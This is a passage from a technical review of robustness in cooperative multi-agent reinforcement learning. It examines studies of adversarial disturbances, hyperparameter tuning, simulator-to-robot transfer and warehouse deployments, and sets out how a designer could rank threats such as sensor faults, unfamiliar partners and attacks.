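With mixed units, MAPPO still won two thirds of its battles under false observations but none with a traitor. The two attacks differ greatly in strength, since one slightly alters some numbers and the other takes complete control of a fighter. Guo and colleagues suggest that QMIX is the more robust algorithm against a traitor because it sometimes won with 11 Marines, but it won only two of 32 battles. Although win rates this close to zero conceal how the algorithms compare, MAPPO earned a higher team reward than QMIX under both attacks and on both maps. By that measure, the algorithm that coped better with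 false observations also coped better with a traitor.

### A study of 13 disturbances

Two algorithms on two maps are too few to measure how robustness to one attack relates to robustness to another. A much larger 2025 study by Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MARLSafe, covers 18 tasks in four simulators.

| Simulator | Tasks | Steps per episode | What the agents control |
|---|---|---|---|
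| Dexterous hands | 6 | about 80 | Two robot hands that push, stack or catch objects |
| Quadrotors | 6 | about 1,600 | Small drones that fly to their goals without colliding |
| Traffic | 3 | about 1,000 | Signals at 25 junctions, or the speeds of cars in a line |
| Voltage | 3 | about 200 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters on a power network |

The paper calls these real-world environments because they model existing robots or draw on infrastructure data, but all the tests ran in simulation. Li and colleagues left out the only traffic task based on a real city, Monaco, because its agents differ in what they observe and do. The signal task they kept uses an artificial grid.

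The study compares MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Train teams without any disturbance, using default hyperparameters. These are the settings that a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate.
2. Change one hyperparameter at a time and train again, which gives 34 settings in all.
3. Freeze each team and test it once undisturbed, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after one has ended.

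With five random seeds, this makes $5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620$ experiments. Each experiment is a test of a trained team, and the formula implies 3,060 such teams. The formula has no factor for the three algorithms, and the paper doesn't explain how the 34 settings divide among them.

Six of the disturbances affect observations and six affect actions. In each group, the disturbance is chosen at random, as the worst option at each step, or by a learned adversary, and it affects either every agent with a budget of 0.1 or one agent with a budget of 0.2. For the thirteenth, which changes the environment, the researchers drew 50 combinations of parameters, such as obstacle size, and recorded the worst result.

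### When a good team is also a robust one

For each disturbance, Li and colleagues measured the correlation between the teams' undisturbed and disturbed returns, after putting returns from different tasks on a common scale. Undisturbed returns predicted disturbed returns well when the disturbance was mild, but less well as the average damage grew. This trend was nearly linear across the disturbances, with a coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, the ability to recover after a disturbance ends. Li and colleagues conclude that improving cooperation can counter mild disturbances, but that severe ones require dedicated methods.

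The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation could fall even if all teams were equally robust. Suppose undisturbed scores $x$ have a standard deviation of 1 across teams, and every team keeps the same share $k$ of its score under a disturbance, apart from random variation $e$ with a standard deviation of 0.3:

$$y = kx + e, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(x, y) = \frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + 0.3^2}}$$

The correlation is 0.94 under a mild disturbance that leaves 80% of the score, and 0.32 under a severe one that leaves 10%. Better teams still do better on average under the severe disturbance, but the differences between teams become small compared with the random variation.

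Undisturbed performance correlated most strongly with performance under environmental changes, with correlations above 0.88 for robustness and 0.95 for resilience. This may be partly because the changes listed in the appendix include the reward for a collision between drones, the length of an episode and the scale of a reward for rotating an object, as well as physical quantities. The worst of 50 results may therefore come from a run with harsher scoring, in which the team behaved much as usual.

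The trend with severity was weak for action disturbances because MADDPG withstood them better than MAPPO and HAPPO did. Without MADDPG, the coefficient for robustness rose from 0.37 to 0.69. MAPPO and HAPPO did better under observation disturbances. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, which resembles the disturbance in the test. They attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to a central critic, which is less convincing because MADDPG has one too.

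Two cases with pairs of drones show that robustness and resilience can occur separately. In one, the drones reached the area around their goals despite small errors in their observations, but could not hold their positions there. They flew normally once the errors stopped. In the other, the drones reached their goal despite extra obstacles. But when a recovery test started them close to the goal with no disturbance, one accelerated too quickly and overshot, and both then had trouble settling. The appendix's headings label these cases "robust" and "resilient" the wrong way round.

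### Between kinds of disturbance

Li and colleagues correlated the teams' scores under each disturbance with their scores under every other. Correlations were lower between disturbances of different types (observation, action and environment) than between two observation disturbances or two action disturbances. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave $F(2, 153) = 9.53$ for robustness and 14.51 for resilience, both with $p < 0.001$.

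The number after the comma in brackets depends on how many correlations were tested, here 156. Thirteen disturbances form only 78 pairs, so the test seems to have counted each pair twice. If so, the correct values of $F$ are about 4.7 and 7.1. Both would still be significant at the 5% level, but the correlations are also not independent, because each disturbance appears in many pairs.

The paper describes the three kinds of disturbance as "uncorrelated" and concludes that robustness does not generalise. The test supports a weaker claim, because a difference between averages doesn't show that the lower average is zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation between two disturbances is 0.8, a team above the median under one has an 80% chance of being above the median under the other. The chance is 67% with a correlation of 0.5, and 50% with no correlation. At 0.5, a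 designer with time for only one test would still learn something useful.

Differences in severity may also lower the correlations. An observation budget of 0.1 limits how far a reading can move, while an action budget of 0.1 is the weight given to a substitute policy, so equal budgets may not do equal damage. In the model above, the correlation is 0.88 between two mild disturbances but only 0.30 between a mild and a severe one. If action disturbances did more damage than observation disturbances, the two groups could therefore seem unrelated even though the same teams tended to do well in both.

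But the model also shows why a high correlation is poor evidence of transfer. Its teams are all equally robust, and their scores correlate at 0.88 only because skilled teams score well in any conditions. A better comparison would adjust each disturbance until it reduced an average team's return by the same percentage, then compare teams with equal undisturbed scores. If the teams that kept more of their return under one disturbance also kept more under another, robustness itself would be carrying over.

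### One agent or every agent

Li and colleagues also found that robustness correlated less between a disturbance of one agent and a disturbance of all agents than between two disturbances of the same scope. A team may need different abilities in the two cases. The other agents can make up for one that acts oddly, but when every agent makes occasional mistakes, each has to tolerate small errors by all the others.

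The two cases also differ in the total amount of disturbance. In a team of five, if a substitute policy replaces one agent's action 20% of the time, a step passes undisturbed with probability 0.8. If substitute policies independently replace each agent's action 10% of the time, the probability is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and it falls further as the team grows.

| Team size | One agent, 20%: undisturbed steps | Every agent, 10%: undisturbed steps | Average replacements per step |
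|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 59% | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| 38 | 80% | 2% | 0.2 and 3.8 |

For a pair of drones, the two disturbances replace almost the same number of actions. On the largest power network, disturbing all agents replaces 19 times as many actions as the other disturbance, so a low correlation there may reflect the difference in severity as much as the difference in scope.

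The main text and the appendix also differ on the learned attack on one agent's actions. The main text gives a budget of 0.2 for all single-agent disturbances, but the appendix states that the adversary controls the agent with probability 1. If the appendix is correct, the agent is always under attack, and comparing this with occasional faults across the team changes both how long the fault lasts and how many agents it affects.

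The statistical evidence for scope is weaker than for the kind of disturbance. The tests gave $F(1, 142) = 4.36$ for robustness and 7.00 for resilience, both with $p < 0.05$. The degrees of freedom imply 144 correlations, which matches a full table of the 12 observation and action disturbances, with each pair counted twice and each disturbance paired with itself. Halving the number of values would reduce $F$ to about 2.1 and 3.5, below the value of about 4 needed for significance. Until somebody recalculates these tests from the original data, the argument about teamwork is stronger evidence than the tests for a difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them.

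### Settings that help or hurt

Hyperparameters mattered more than the choice among the three algorithms in 9 of the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues compared each changed setting with the default, and fitted a regression to see which individual gains persisted when they combined settings. A regression weight near 1 means a setting's individual effect carried over to the combination, and a negative weight means the combination tended to gain less where the setting had helped more. All $t$ values in the table have $p < 0.001$.

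| Choice | Advice | Separate test, $t$ | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Only for similar agents | 7.0 | 0.89 (on) |
| GAE | Off | 7.4 | −0.57 (off) |
| PopArt | Off | 4.8 | 2.05 (off) |
| Critic's learning rate | Higher than the actor's | 10.0 | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU | Instead of ReLU | 6.3 | −0.24 |
| Early stopping | On | 6.2 | Not included |

Parameter sharing gives all agents the same neural network, which makes learning more efficient but hinders agents that need different skills, such as inverters at different points of a power grid. Li and colleagues add that agents with a shared policy assume the others will act as they would, so the policy performs worse when a disturbance makes this false. Sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike, which explains its positive weight in the combinations.

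GAE, or generalised advantage estimation, is a way to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. It compares the critic's prediction $V$ with what happened at each later step and adds up the surprises $\delta$, with less weight on distant ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

GAE is standard practice. Kim and colleagues use it with $\lambda = 0.95$, and *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) uses the same value in environments that include Overcooked and Hanabi. Li and colleagues suspect that GAE hurts when rewards are sparse or irregular, because the critic then predicts poorly and its errors enter every $\delta$. As a preliminary check, they compared rewards in the robot-hand simulator with those in a simulator of walking robots, where GAE works well, and found the robot-hand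 rewards harder to predict.

PopArt continually rescales the values that the critic learns to predict. Li and colleagues think it is unnecessary when the reward scale is stable. They also tested all three practices with undisturbed MAPPO teams on familiar benchmarks. The table gives the teams' returns.

| Task | All three on | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
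| SMAC, 3 Marines | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Simple Spread | −27.6 | −26.1 | −31.9 | −27.3 |
| Simulated ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| Simulated cheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Turning off GAE or PopArt greatly reduced the returns of the simulated animals, so the advice to turn them off does not apply to every task. These tests also did not measure robustness, because the researchers disturbed none of the teams.

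In theory, a faster critic makes learning more stable because it can keep up with changes in the actor's behaviour. This setting helped both on its own and in combination.

A network unit with the ReLU activation function outputs zero for every negative input, and some of these units stop responding to any training data. Li and colleagues argue that a disturbance can suddenly activate such a unit and introduce an error. Leaky ReLU lets a small part of a negative input through, so the unit keeps learning. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has shown that reactivated units caused the failures in these teams, and the negative weight does not support using Leaky ReLU in combination with other changes.

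More exploration helped MAPPO and HAPPO on all three measures. Forkel and colleagues found that a higher entropy coefficient also improves play with unfamiliar partners, so this setting may protect against more than one kind of change. But in the combinations, the highest coefficient tested, 0.1, had a weight of 1.23 for robustness and −1.10 for undisturbed performance.

A lower discount factor was useful in combinations for tasks with short episodes. Li and colleagues attribute this to faster learning when distant rewards matter less. Another reason may be that training against a contamination set can amount to lowering the discount factor. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to a contamination level of about 0.04, and lowering it to 0.9 corresponds to about 0.09. Some teams may therefore have received a form of robust training by accident.

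### How large the gains are

With the best combination of settings for each task, undisturbed performance rose by an average of 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. Li and colleagues then applied these settings to ERNIE, which discourages sudden changes of behaviour, and found gains of 89.4%, 65.8% and 83.0% on the same three measures over ERNIE with default settings. Robust methods evidently need tuning too. The comparison does not show how much ERNIE adds to a well-tuned ordinary team.

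The percentages probably do not mean that returns rose by these amounts. For individual settings, the paper measures change relative to the distance between a default team and an untrained one:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

If an untrained team earns 10 under attack, a default team 12 and a tuned team 13, the gain from tuning is 50% on this scale, although the return is only 8% higher. The scale becomes very sensitive when an attack lowers the default team's return almost to that of an untrained team. This may be why the paper reports that changing one setting can alter robustness by as much as 1,123%. To limit such extremes, Li and colleagues capped outlying values before averaging.

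Choosing policies and settings by their scores also inflates the gains. Early stopping here means saving the version of the policy with the highest sum of undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience. The saved version can't do worse than the final one on that sum, so the significant result for early stopping follows partly from how the version was chosen. The researchers chose the best combination of settings for each task in the same way.

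Chance can make the best-scoring of many versions look better than it is. If 20 versions of a policy are equally robust and the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 9 points too high. In the combinations, early stopping improved robustness by 13.6% but undisturbed performance by only 2.9% and resilience by 2.5%. Some of the gain in robustness is probably real, because robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off. Testing the saved versions again with new random seeds would show how much of the gain is real.

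Choosing a version this way also requires the relevant disturbances to be available during training. Li and colleagues could test this limit with the teams they already have by choosing versions based on 12 disturbances and reporting results only on the thirteenth. If early stopping still helped, the chosen teams would be robust to more than the disturbances used to choose them.

### Training on one disturbance and testing on another

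The correlations describe teams that happened to differ in robustness, none of which had trained with a disturbance. They do not directly answer whether training against disturbance $A$ helps under disturbance $B$. A direct measure would compare three teams, an ordinary one $\pi_0$ and two trained against $A$ and $B$:

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{J(\pi_A; B) - J(\pi_0; B)}{J(\pi_B; B) - J(\pi_0; B)}$$

A value of 1 means training against $A$ helps as much under $B$ as training against $B$ itself, 0 means it does not help, and a negative value means it does harm. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a wide range of disturbances, or a replication of the study by Li and colleagues.

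They cite two robust methods as examples of failed transfer. EIR-MAPPO, which trains a team to expect a traitor, remained vulnerable to false observations. M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for small changes in all the others' actions, failed when one agent's actions changed a great deal. In its own paper's tests, however, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines on average across disturbances that included noisy observations. Both accounts can be right, because a method can do well on average and still fail under one disturbance, and a team can beat the baselines and still lose much of its return.

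There is also evidence that training for one disturbance can help with another. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, robust QMIX and VDN teams trained for changed dynamics also coped better with noisy observations. QMIX and VDN are value-based methods, whereas Li and colleagues studied only policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and acknowledge this as a limitation. MARLSafe found large differences between QMIX and MAPPO under false observations, so transfer may also differ for value-based teams.

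Lee and colleagues report that teams trained to cope with broken interaction did better than teams trained with earlier robust methods, both under various attacks and when some agents were missing. Their training disturbs both observations and actions, so part of the benefit may come from covering more kinds of disturbance. The missing agents are a better test of transfer because an absent team-mate differs from one that acts badly, although both leave the rest of the team with less help.

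Research on single agents points towards limited transfer. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared published benchmark results and ran their own experiments with three algorithms in a small grid world. The ranking of the methods depended on which part of the environment changed, and no method was best under every change. The method that does best in one robustness test may therefore be the wrong choice for another disturbance, even if all the methods retain some of their robustness. The 13 disturbances in the study of teams did not include lost messages, unfamiliar partners or tampering during training, so the study provides no evidence about transfer to or from these.

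## Which changes matter most in deployment

Designers rarely have time to prepare a team of agents for every disturbance, and robustness to one kind only partly carries over to others. They therefore need to rank the changes the team will face in deployment to decide which to prepare for first. Benchmarks measure how much damage a change does, but not how often it happens outside the laboratory.

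### What a ranking needs

For changes that arise by chance, a natural measure is the expected loss. Let $p$ be the share of scheduled episodes in which the change occurs, $\ell$ the share of such an episode's return that the team loses, and $m$ the further loss during recovery, counted in whole episodes. As a share of the undisturbed return, the expected loss is

$$L = p\,(\ell + m)$$

In an invented example, a warehouse team loses a sensor in 20% of episodes, and each dropout reduces the episode's return by 10%. An intruder takes over a robot in 0.1% of episodes, which reduces the return to zero. If both problems end with the episode, $m$ is zero, and the expected loss of return is 2% from sensor dropout and 0.1% from takeovers. With these numbers, the designer should work on the sensors first.

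Recovery time alone can reverse this order. If each takeover also damages the robots and stops work for the next 50 episodes, the expected loss from takeovers is $0.001 \times 51$, or 5.1%.

The calculation also fails if the intruder chooses when to strike. Suppose that recovery is instant again, but that one episode in 1,000 is worth 50 ordinary ones, for example because a large order is due. Taking over one episode in 1,000 at random still causes an average loss of 0.1%, but taking over the valuable one each time causes a loss of 50/1,049, or 4.8%. An intruder that strikes more often than once in 50 episodes causes a larger loss than the sensor dropouts, even if it takes over only ordinary episodes.

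Past frequency is a poor guide to $p$ in such cases, because an attacker who finds a method that works will probably use it again. The designer instead needs to estimate the worst-case loss under a stated threat model and judge who would want to cause it.

A loss that training can prevent may deserve more effort than a larger expected loss that it cannot. When Gao and colleagues lengthened message delays, most methods lost reward mainly because the task had become harder, and further training could not recover that part of the loss. The return may also leave out harm such as an injury, which the designer then has to weigh separately.

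### From simulator to laboratory robots

Moving a team from a simulator to physical robots changes the dynamics and the sensing at once. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) measures the effect on the Robotarium, a remotely accessible test bed of small wheeled robots. The agents in each team trained together with QMIX, MAPPO, independent PPO (IPPO) or PQN, a newer form of Q-learning that needs no store of past experience. For each algorithm and task, the researchers took the best of five trained teams and ran it five times on the robots, for a total of 160 runs over eight tasks. The table gives average rewards in simulation and on hardware for five of the tasks.

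| Task | PQN | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 26.1 / 24.7 | 25.2 / 26.1 | 23.6 / 23.9 | 29.3 / 29.3 |
| Material Transport | −6.1 / −6.1 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 0.4 / −0.3 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
| Foraging | 6.2 / 5.2 | 6.2 / 5.2 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 6.6 / 11.0 |
| Predator Prey | 44.0 / 14.0 | 4.0 / 36.0 | 14.0 / 6.0 | 52.0 / 28.1 |
| Continuous warehouse | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

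Hardware did not consistently lower the reward. Across all eight tasks, the average reward was higher on hardware than in simulation in 16 of the 32 combinations of task and algorithm, lower in 12 and the same in four. Some of these differences are due to chance. QMIX earned 0.8 in the simulated runs of the continuous warehouse task and 6.2 on hardware. But the five QMIX teams had averaged 3.6 over 100 simulated episodes each, so the 0.8 was probably an unlucky sample.

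The largest drops came in Predator Prey, where reward fell by 68% for PQN and 46% for IPPO between simulation and physical robots. The researchers explain that a small change in a robot's position can make the prey react differently, and the physical run then diverges from the simulated one. In most of the other tasks, the robots interact with a static environment and small errors stay small. A simulator that is accurate for single robots may therefore still be inaccurate for a team.

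As a remedy, the researchers added noise to the actions during training. They tested this in Predator Prey with 15 trials per condition. PQN's reward rose from 16.0 to 46.7 on hardware and from 30.0 to 66.7 in simulation. The share of reward lost in the transfer to hardware therefore fell from 47% to 30%, although the gap in points grew. For QMIX, the gap almost disappeared, but its average reward on hardware fell from 26.0 to 18.0, a drop within the margin of error.

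No robots collided in any of these runs. A safety layer alters any speed command that would lead to a collision, so the absence of collisions is evidence about that layer and not about the learned policies.

*Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (Llanes, Jensen and Coogan, 2026) tested a drone that lands on a moving rover. The drone and rover were trained together with MAPPO, in two versions. In one, a plain network outputs the commands directly. In the other, the network sets short-term goals, and a model-predictive controller uses a physical model of each machine to calculate commands the machine can carry out. The plain network learned faster in simulation, but in laboratory trials it landed the drone in three of five attempts, while the version with the controller succeeded in all five.

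The plain network's successful landings were about as accurate as the controller's, within eight centimetres of the target, but its two failures missed by roughly half a metre. If the two versions were equally reliable, both failures would still fall on the plain network about 22% of the time. The controller's five successes in five attempts are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to 45%. A larger simulated test gives more support to the controller. Llanes and colleagues simulated two drones luring two pursuers into a collision, and varied each drone's mass by up to 10 grams around the 40.6 grams used in training. The version with the controller never won less often than the plain network, but it took 162 hours to train, compared with 27.

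Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, moved a jointly trained team of two robots from a simulator to a six-metre-square test area. The robots had to collect parts from two machines and deliver them, although their arms were switched off and a laptop simulated the machines. The policy had trained without noise and issued 20 commands per second. On hardware, the researchers tried several command rates, testing each one once for one minute in each layout.

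The researchers also recreated both layouts in the simulator, this time with position errors of about ten centimetres. In the harder layout, the simulated robots occasionally collided at low command rates but never above 20 commands per second, which suggested that faster commands could compensate for noise. On hardware, the fastest rate, 120 per second, did worse than 20, 40 and 60 in the first layout, and the researchers left it out of the second. The physical lidar took only 34 readings per second, so a robot at the fastest rate issued several commands per reading. The simulation included the same limit, so slow lidar cannot fully explain why the fastest rate did worse on hardware.

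Errors in how robots move may do more harm than errors in what they sense. Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 30 simulated robot arms that pooled their experience to learn one reaching policy but had no joint task. Learning was more robust to sensing errors than to movement errors, and performance dropped significantly when half the arms had a large constant movement error. The comparison is slightly uneven because the policy outputs a small displacement at every step. A movement error of five millimetres therefore pushes the gripper off course repeatedly, whereas a constant sensor error of the same size only misplaces it by that amount.

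*KlaskTron* (2026) gives evidence about movement errors from real hardware, though in a table-top game between opponents. Policies trained in simulation with randomised conditions failed immediately on the hardware because the real motors responded to commands differently from the simulated ones. After the researchers added a learned model of the motors to the simulator, the policies transferred without further training, even with the randomisation switched off. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) lists similar obstacles for industrial robot arms: differences in dynamics, command rates and mechanical limits.

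Cooperative reinforcement learning has also been applied to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026) tuned such models for teams of two to four robots with a shared reward. They studied changes in the starting configuration, such as where objects and arms are placed. They tried the model from many configurations and asked people for demonstrations only for those where it always failed.

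On four difficult simulated tasks, these demonstrations raised the final success rate from 61.5% to 69.0%. On three laboratory tasks for two robot arms, such as handing over an object, the full method's success rate was 44 percentage points higher than that of imitating human demonstrations alone. That gain reflects both better skill and better coverage of starting positions.

### Warehouses and traffic

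A warehouse's workload changes every season, whereas laboratory robots face a new environment once, when they leave the simulator. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) studies how Amazon's sorting centres assign chutes to package destinations. Each of 120 destinations is an agent that requests some of 187 chutes, and a central program resolves competing requests. When no chute is free for a package, robots send it round again, which the study calls recirculation. The agents learn together. All the tests ran in simulation, based on patterns in several years of package data.

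A team trained on one year's pattern did worse on the other three years' patterns. Liu and colleagues then trained a robust team to prepare for the worst of 21 patterns at each decision. Its recirculation rate, averaged over the 21 patterns, was 80% lower than the ordinary team's. They also trained a separate team for each pattern, a control that most studies of changed conditions lack. These specialised teams lowered the rate by 85%, so most of the ordinary team's recirculation came from training on the wrong pattern, not from the patterns being harder.

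The 80% figure does not apply to every measure. Recirculated packages fell by 34%, and throughput rose by 5.6%, compared with a 9.8% rise for the specialised teams. Liu and colleagues also assume the same total number of packages every day, so the tests do not include a holiday surge. For confidentiality, they publish only relative figures for the large simulation, so readers cannot calculate what the changes cost Amazon.

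*Late Autumn* (2026) gives a reason to expect few other changes within one warehouse. Sites differ in layout, fleet size and demand, but each runs the same layout and largely fixed processes every day. The study uses path planning instead of learned team policies. Language-model agents rewrote the planner for one site, and the best versions beat the original by 22–63% in new simulations of that site. These versions also kept a significant gain in 40 of 42 other configurations, so fitting a planner closely to one site does not necessarily make it fragile elsewhere.

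Radio links can fail inside a warehouse too. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) combines a predictor that fills in missing information with a filter that corrects unsafe commands. In simulation, robot teams using this method completed more tasks when messages were lost.

For traffic signals and road vehicles, Li and colleagues tested jointly trained teams only in simulation. *HALight*'s small increase in travel time reflects only lost messages. Neither result shows how much performance would drop on a real street, where roadworks, unusual demand and human drivers could all change the dynamics at once.

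### Closed teams built by one owner

The Robotarium and the sorting centres resemble a common kind of deployment, in which one owner builds, trains and operates the whole team. For such teams, one can argue that changed dynamics and faulty sensing matter most:

1. The members trained together, so they share conventions.
2. Outsiders cannot reach the robots, the data or the communication links.
3. The physical machines and the workload always differ somewhat from the simulator.

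The third premise has the best support, from the failed transfer in *KlaskTron* and the effect of new package patterns on Amazon's simulated teams. Dynamics also rank high under this premise because a wrong motor model affects every episode. This makes $p$ equal to 1, so a loss of only 3% would exceed the 2% for the hypothetical sensor dropout.

The premise that a fleet shares conventions may not hold when its owner updates the software. A cautious owner may install a newly trained policy on half the fleet first. The two halves then use policies from separate training runs, like the Hanabi agents that failed with one another's partners. Retraining from the old policy might preserve its conventions, but a designer would have to test this.

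A different objection is that the owner can measure a lasting difference and correct for it. Once the simulator includes an accurate motor model, the remaining losses may come mainly from rarer problems, such as a broken wheel or a long radio failure. Changed dynamics would then cause most of the losses only before the first round of corrections.

### People and other firms' agents

A delivery robot that works among people or another company's robots meets unfamiliar partners in almost every episode. Its designer usually cannot train it with those partners in advance. If mismatched habits also reduce performance more than noisy sensors or worn motors do, partner mismatch should rank first.

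The best evidence on how much performance drops with unfamiliar partners comes from games. In Hanabi, players from a board-game club scored far more with an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions than with an ordinary one. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues found that much of the drop remained after they controlled for the partner being a weaker player. None of the laboratory robot trials paired robots that had trained separately, so we can't tell from them whether unfamiliar partners reduce performance more or less than physical errors do.

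Hanabi may exaggerate the problem of working with unfamiliar partners because its players depend on codes. On a road, traffic law and lane markings establish many conventions before two vehicles meet. People also adapt to a machine that behaves predictably, so the loss in performance may shrink after the first few encounters. Results averaged over first meetings would then overstate the loss for workers who share a site with the same robots every day.

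How much partner mismatch hurts performance also depends on training. Forkel and colleagues removed nearly all of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in Hanabi by raising one coefficient, at least for agents from the same program. If that carried over to people and physical tasks, partner mismatch would still be common but do little harm.

### Teams whose failure would benefit someone

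A competitor, thief or extortionist might gain if a team failed. The argument that attacks then matter more than any accident has four premises:

1. Somebody gains from the failure.
2. That person can obtain access to a sensor, a message link, a team member or the training process.
3. The expected gain exceeds the cost of the attempt.
4. A successful attack does severe damage.

Simulated attacks strongly support the last premise. Feeding false observations to one agent, or planting a backdoor in one, made StarCraft teams lose most or all of their battles. The evidence from physical robots is weaker, because most of the honest e-puck2 robots still gathered in the run shown.

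Most published attacks assume that the attacker already has access, so access and cost are the doubtful steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker and an attempt costs 30, including the risk of punishment. A defence that lowers the chance of success from 80% to 40% reduces the expected gain from 80 to 40, which is still more than the attempt costs. Lowering the chance to 25% makes the attack unprofitable. A defence can therefore greatly reduce the damage per attempt without changing the number of attempts, and then stop them with a small further improvement.

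Ordinary security, such as locked cabinets and signed software updates, may be a less expensive way to make attacks harder to carry out than robust training is to make them less likely to succeed. This affects the choice of remedy more than the ranking, because an owner who relies on locks still treats attack as the most important threat.

### Training choices against kinds of change

A fourth view is that the designer's choices matter more than the kind of change the team faces. This view assumes that the same change affects differently trained teams very differently, and that a good choice helps under many kinds of change.

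The Robotarium results support the first assumption. In seven of the eight tasks, the best and worst algorithms differed more on hardware than any algorithm changed between simulator and hardware. The simulated factory tests also support it, since a new network design doubled the number of parts MAPPO delivered per episode, from 1.6 to 3.3. In their tests of 13 disturbances, Li and colleagues also found that ordinary training settings had large effects.

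These comparisons depend on which options the researchers included. Adding one very poor algorithm makes training choices look more important, and adding one extreme disturbance makes them look less important. The factory comparison also measures performance without any disturbance, so it shows that design affects skill, but not whether design helps preserve that skill when conditions change.

The second assumption has less support. Turning off generalised advantage estimation, for example, helped overall in Li and colleagues' 18 tasks but greatly reduced the returns of their simulated animals. In the drone trials, the plain network was the better choice during training but did worse on hardware, so a designer who compared the two only in simulation could have picked the wrong one.

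A fairer test would use the same algorithms and settings under every disturbance, with each disturbance adjusted to do the same average damage. Researchers could then measure how much of the variation in scores is due to training, how much to the disturbance, and how much to particular combinations of the two. If the combinations accounted for a large share, the best training choice would depend on the expected change, and the fourth view would lose much of its practical value.

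### Where the claims conflict

The first three claims mostly describe different deployments. A sealed warehouse, a shared pavement and a convoy carrying valuables differ in how often partners change and in who gains from a failure, so each can have a different top threat without the claims contradicting each other. A single deployment can also face more than one kind of threat. A warehouse closed to outsiders is still exposed through its supply chain if the owner buys a trained policy from a contractor, and the owner's threat model should then include backdoors.

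Preparing an agent for unfamiliar partners can conflict with preparing it for attacks. An agent that works with strangers has to tolerate unexpected behaviour that an agent guarding against hostile team-mates would treat as a warning sign. If an agent learned what to suspect among familiar team-mates, it may mistake an honest partner with unfamiliar habits for an attacker. Training with both honest strangers and hostile partners might teach the agent to tell them apart, but it has to do so early enough in an episode to act on the difference.

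Tuning, the subject of the fourth claim, takes time and money that could go to modelling motors or testing the team with unfamiliar partners. It is a sensible start when a team still performs poorly in normal conditions, because it can raise performance whether or not conditions later change. But it is a poor substitute for information about the deployment, because the designer has to choose settings using a test that includes the changes the team will face.

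Incident records that sort failures by cause could settle part of this dispute, but none of the laboratory or warehouse studies uses them. A useful record would include total operating time, so that failure rates can be calculated, along with the cost of each failure and the time until normal work resumed. It would also need to allow several causes per failure. If a small position error makes another agent react differently and the team then miscoordinates, the single label "sensor fault" omits the agent's reaction and the miscoordination.

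Even a careful record must be long before an owner can use it to estimate how often rare events happen. To establish with 95% confidence that takeovers occur in fewer than 0.1% of episodes, an owner needs almost 3,000 episodes without one. That calculation also assumes the risk is the same in every episode, which is false if an attacker waits for a valuable shipment.
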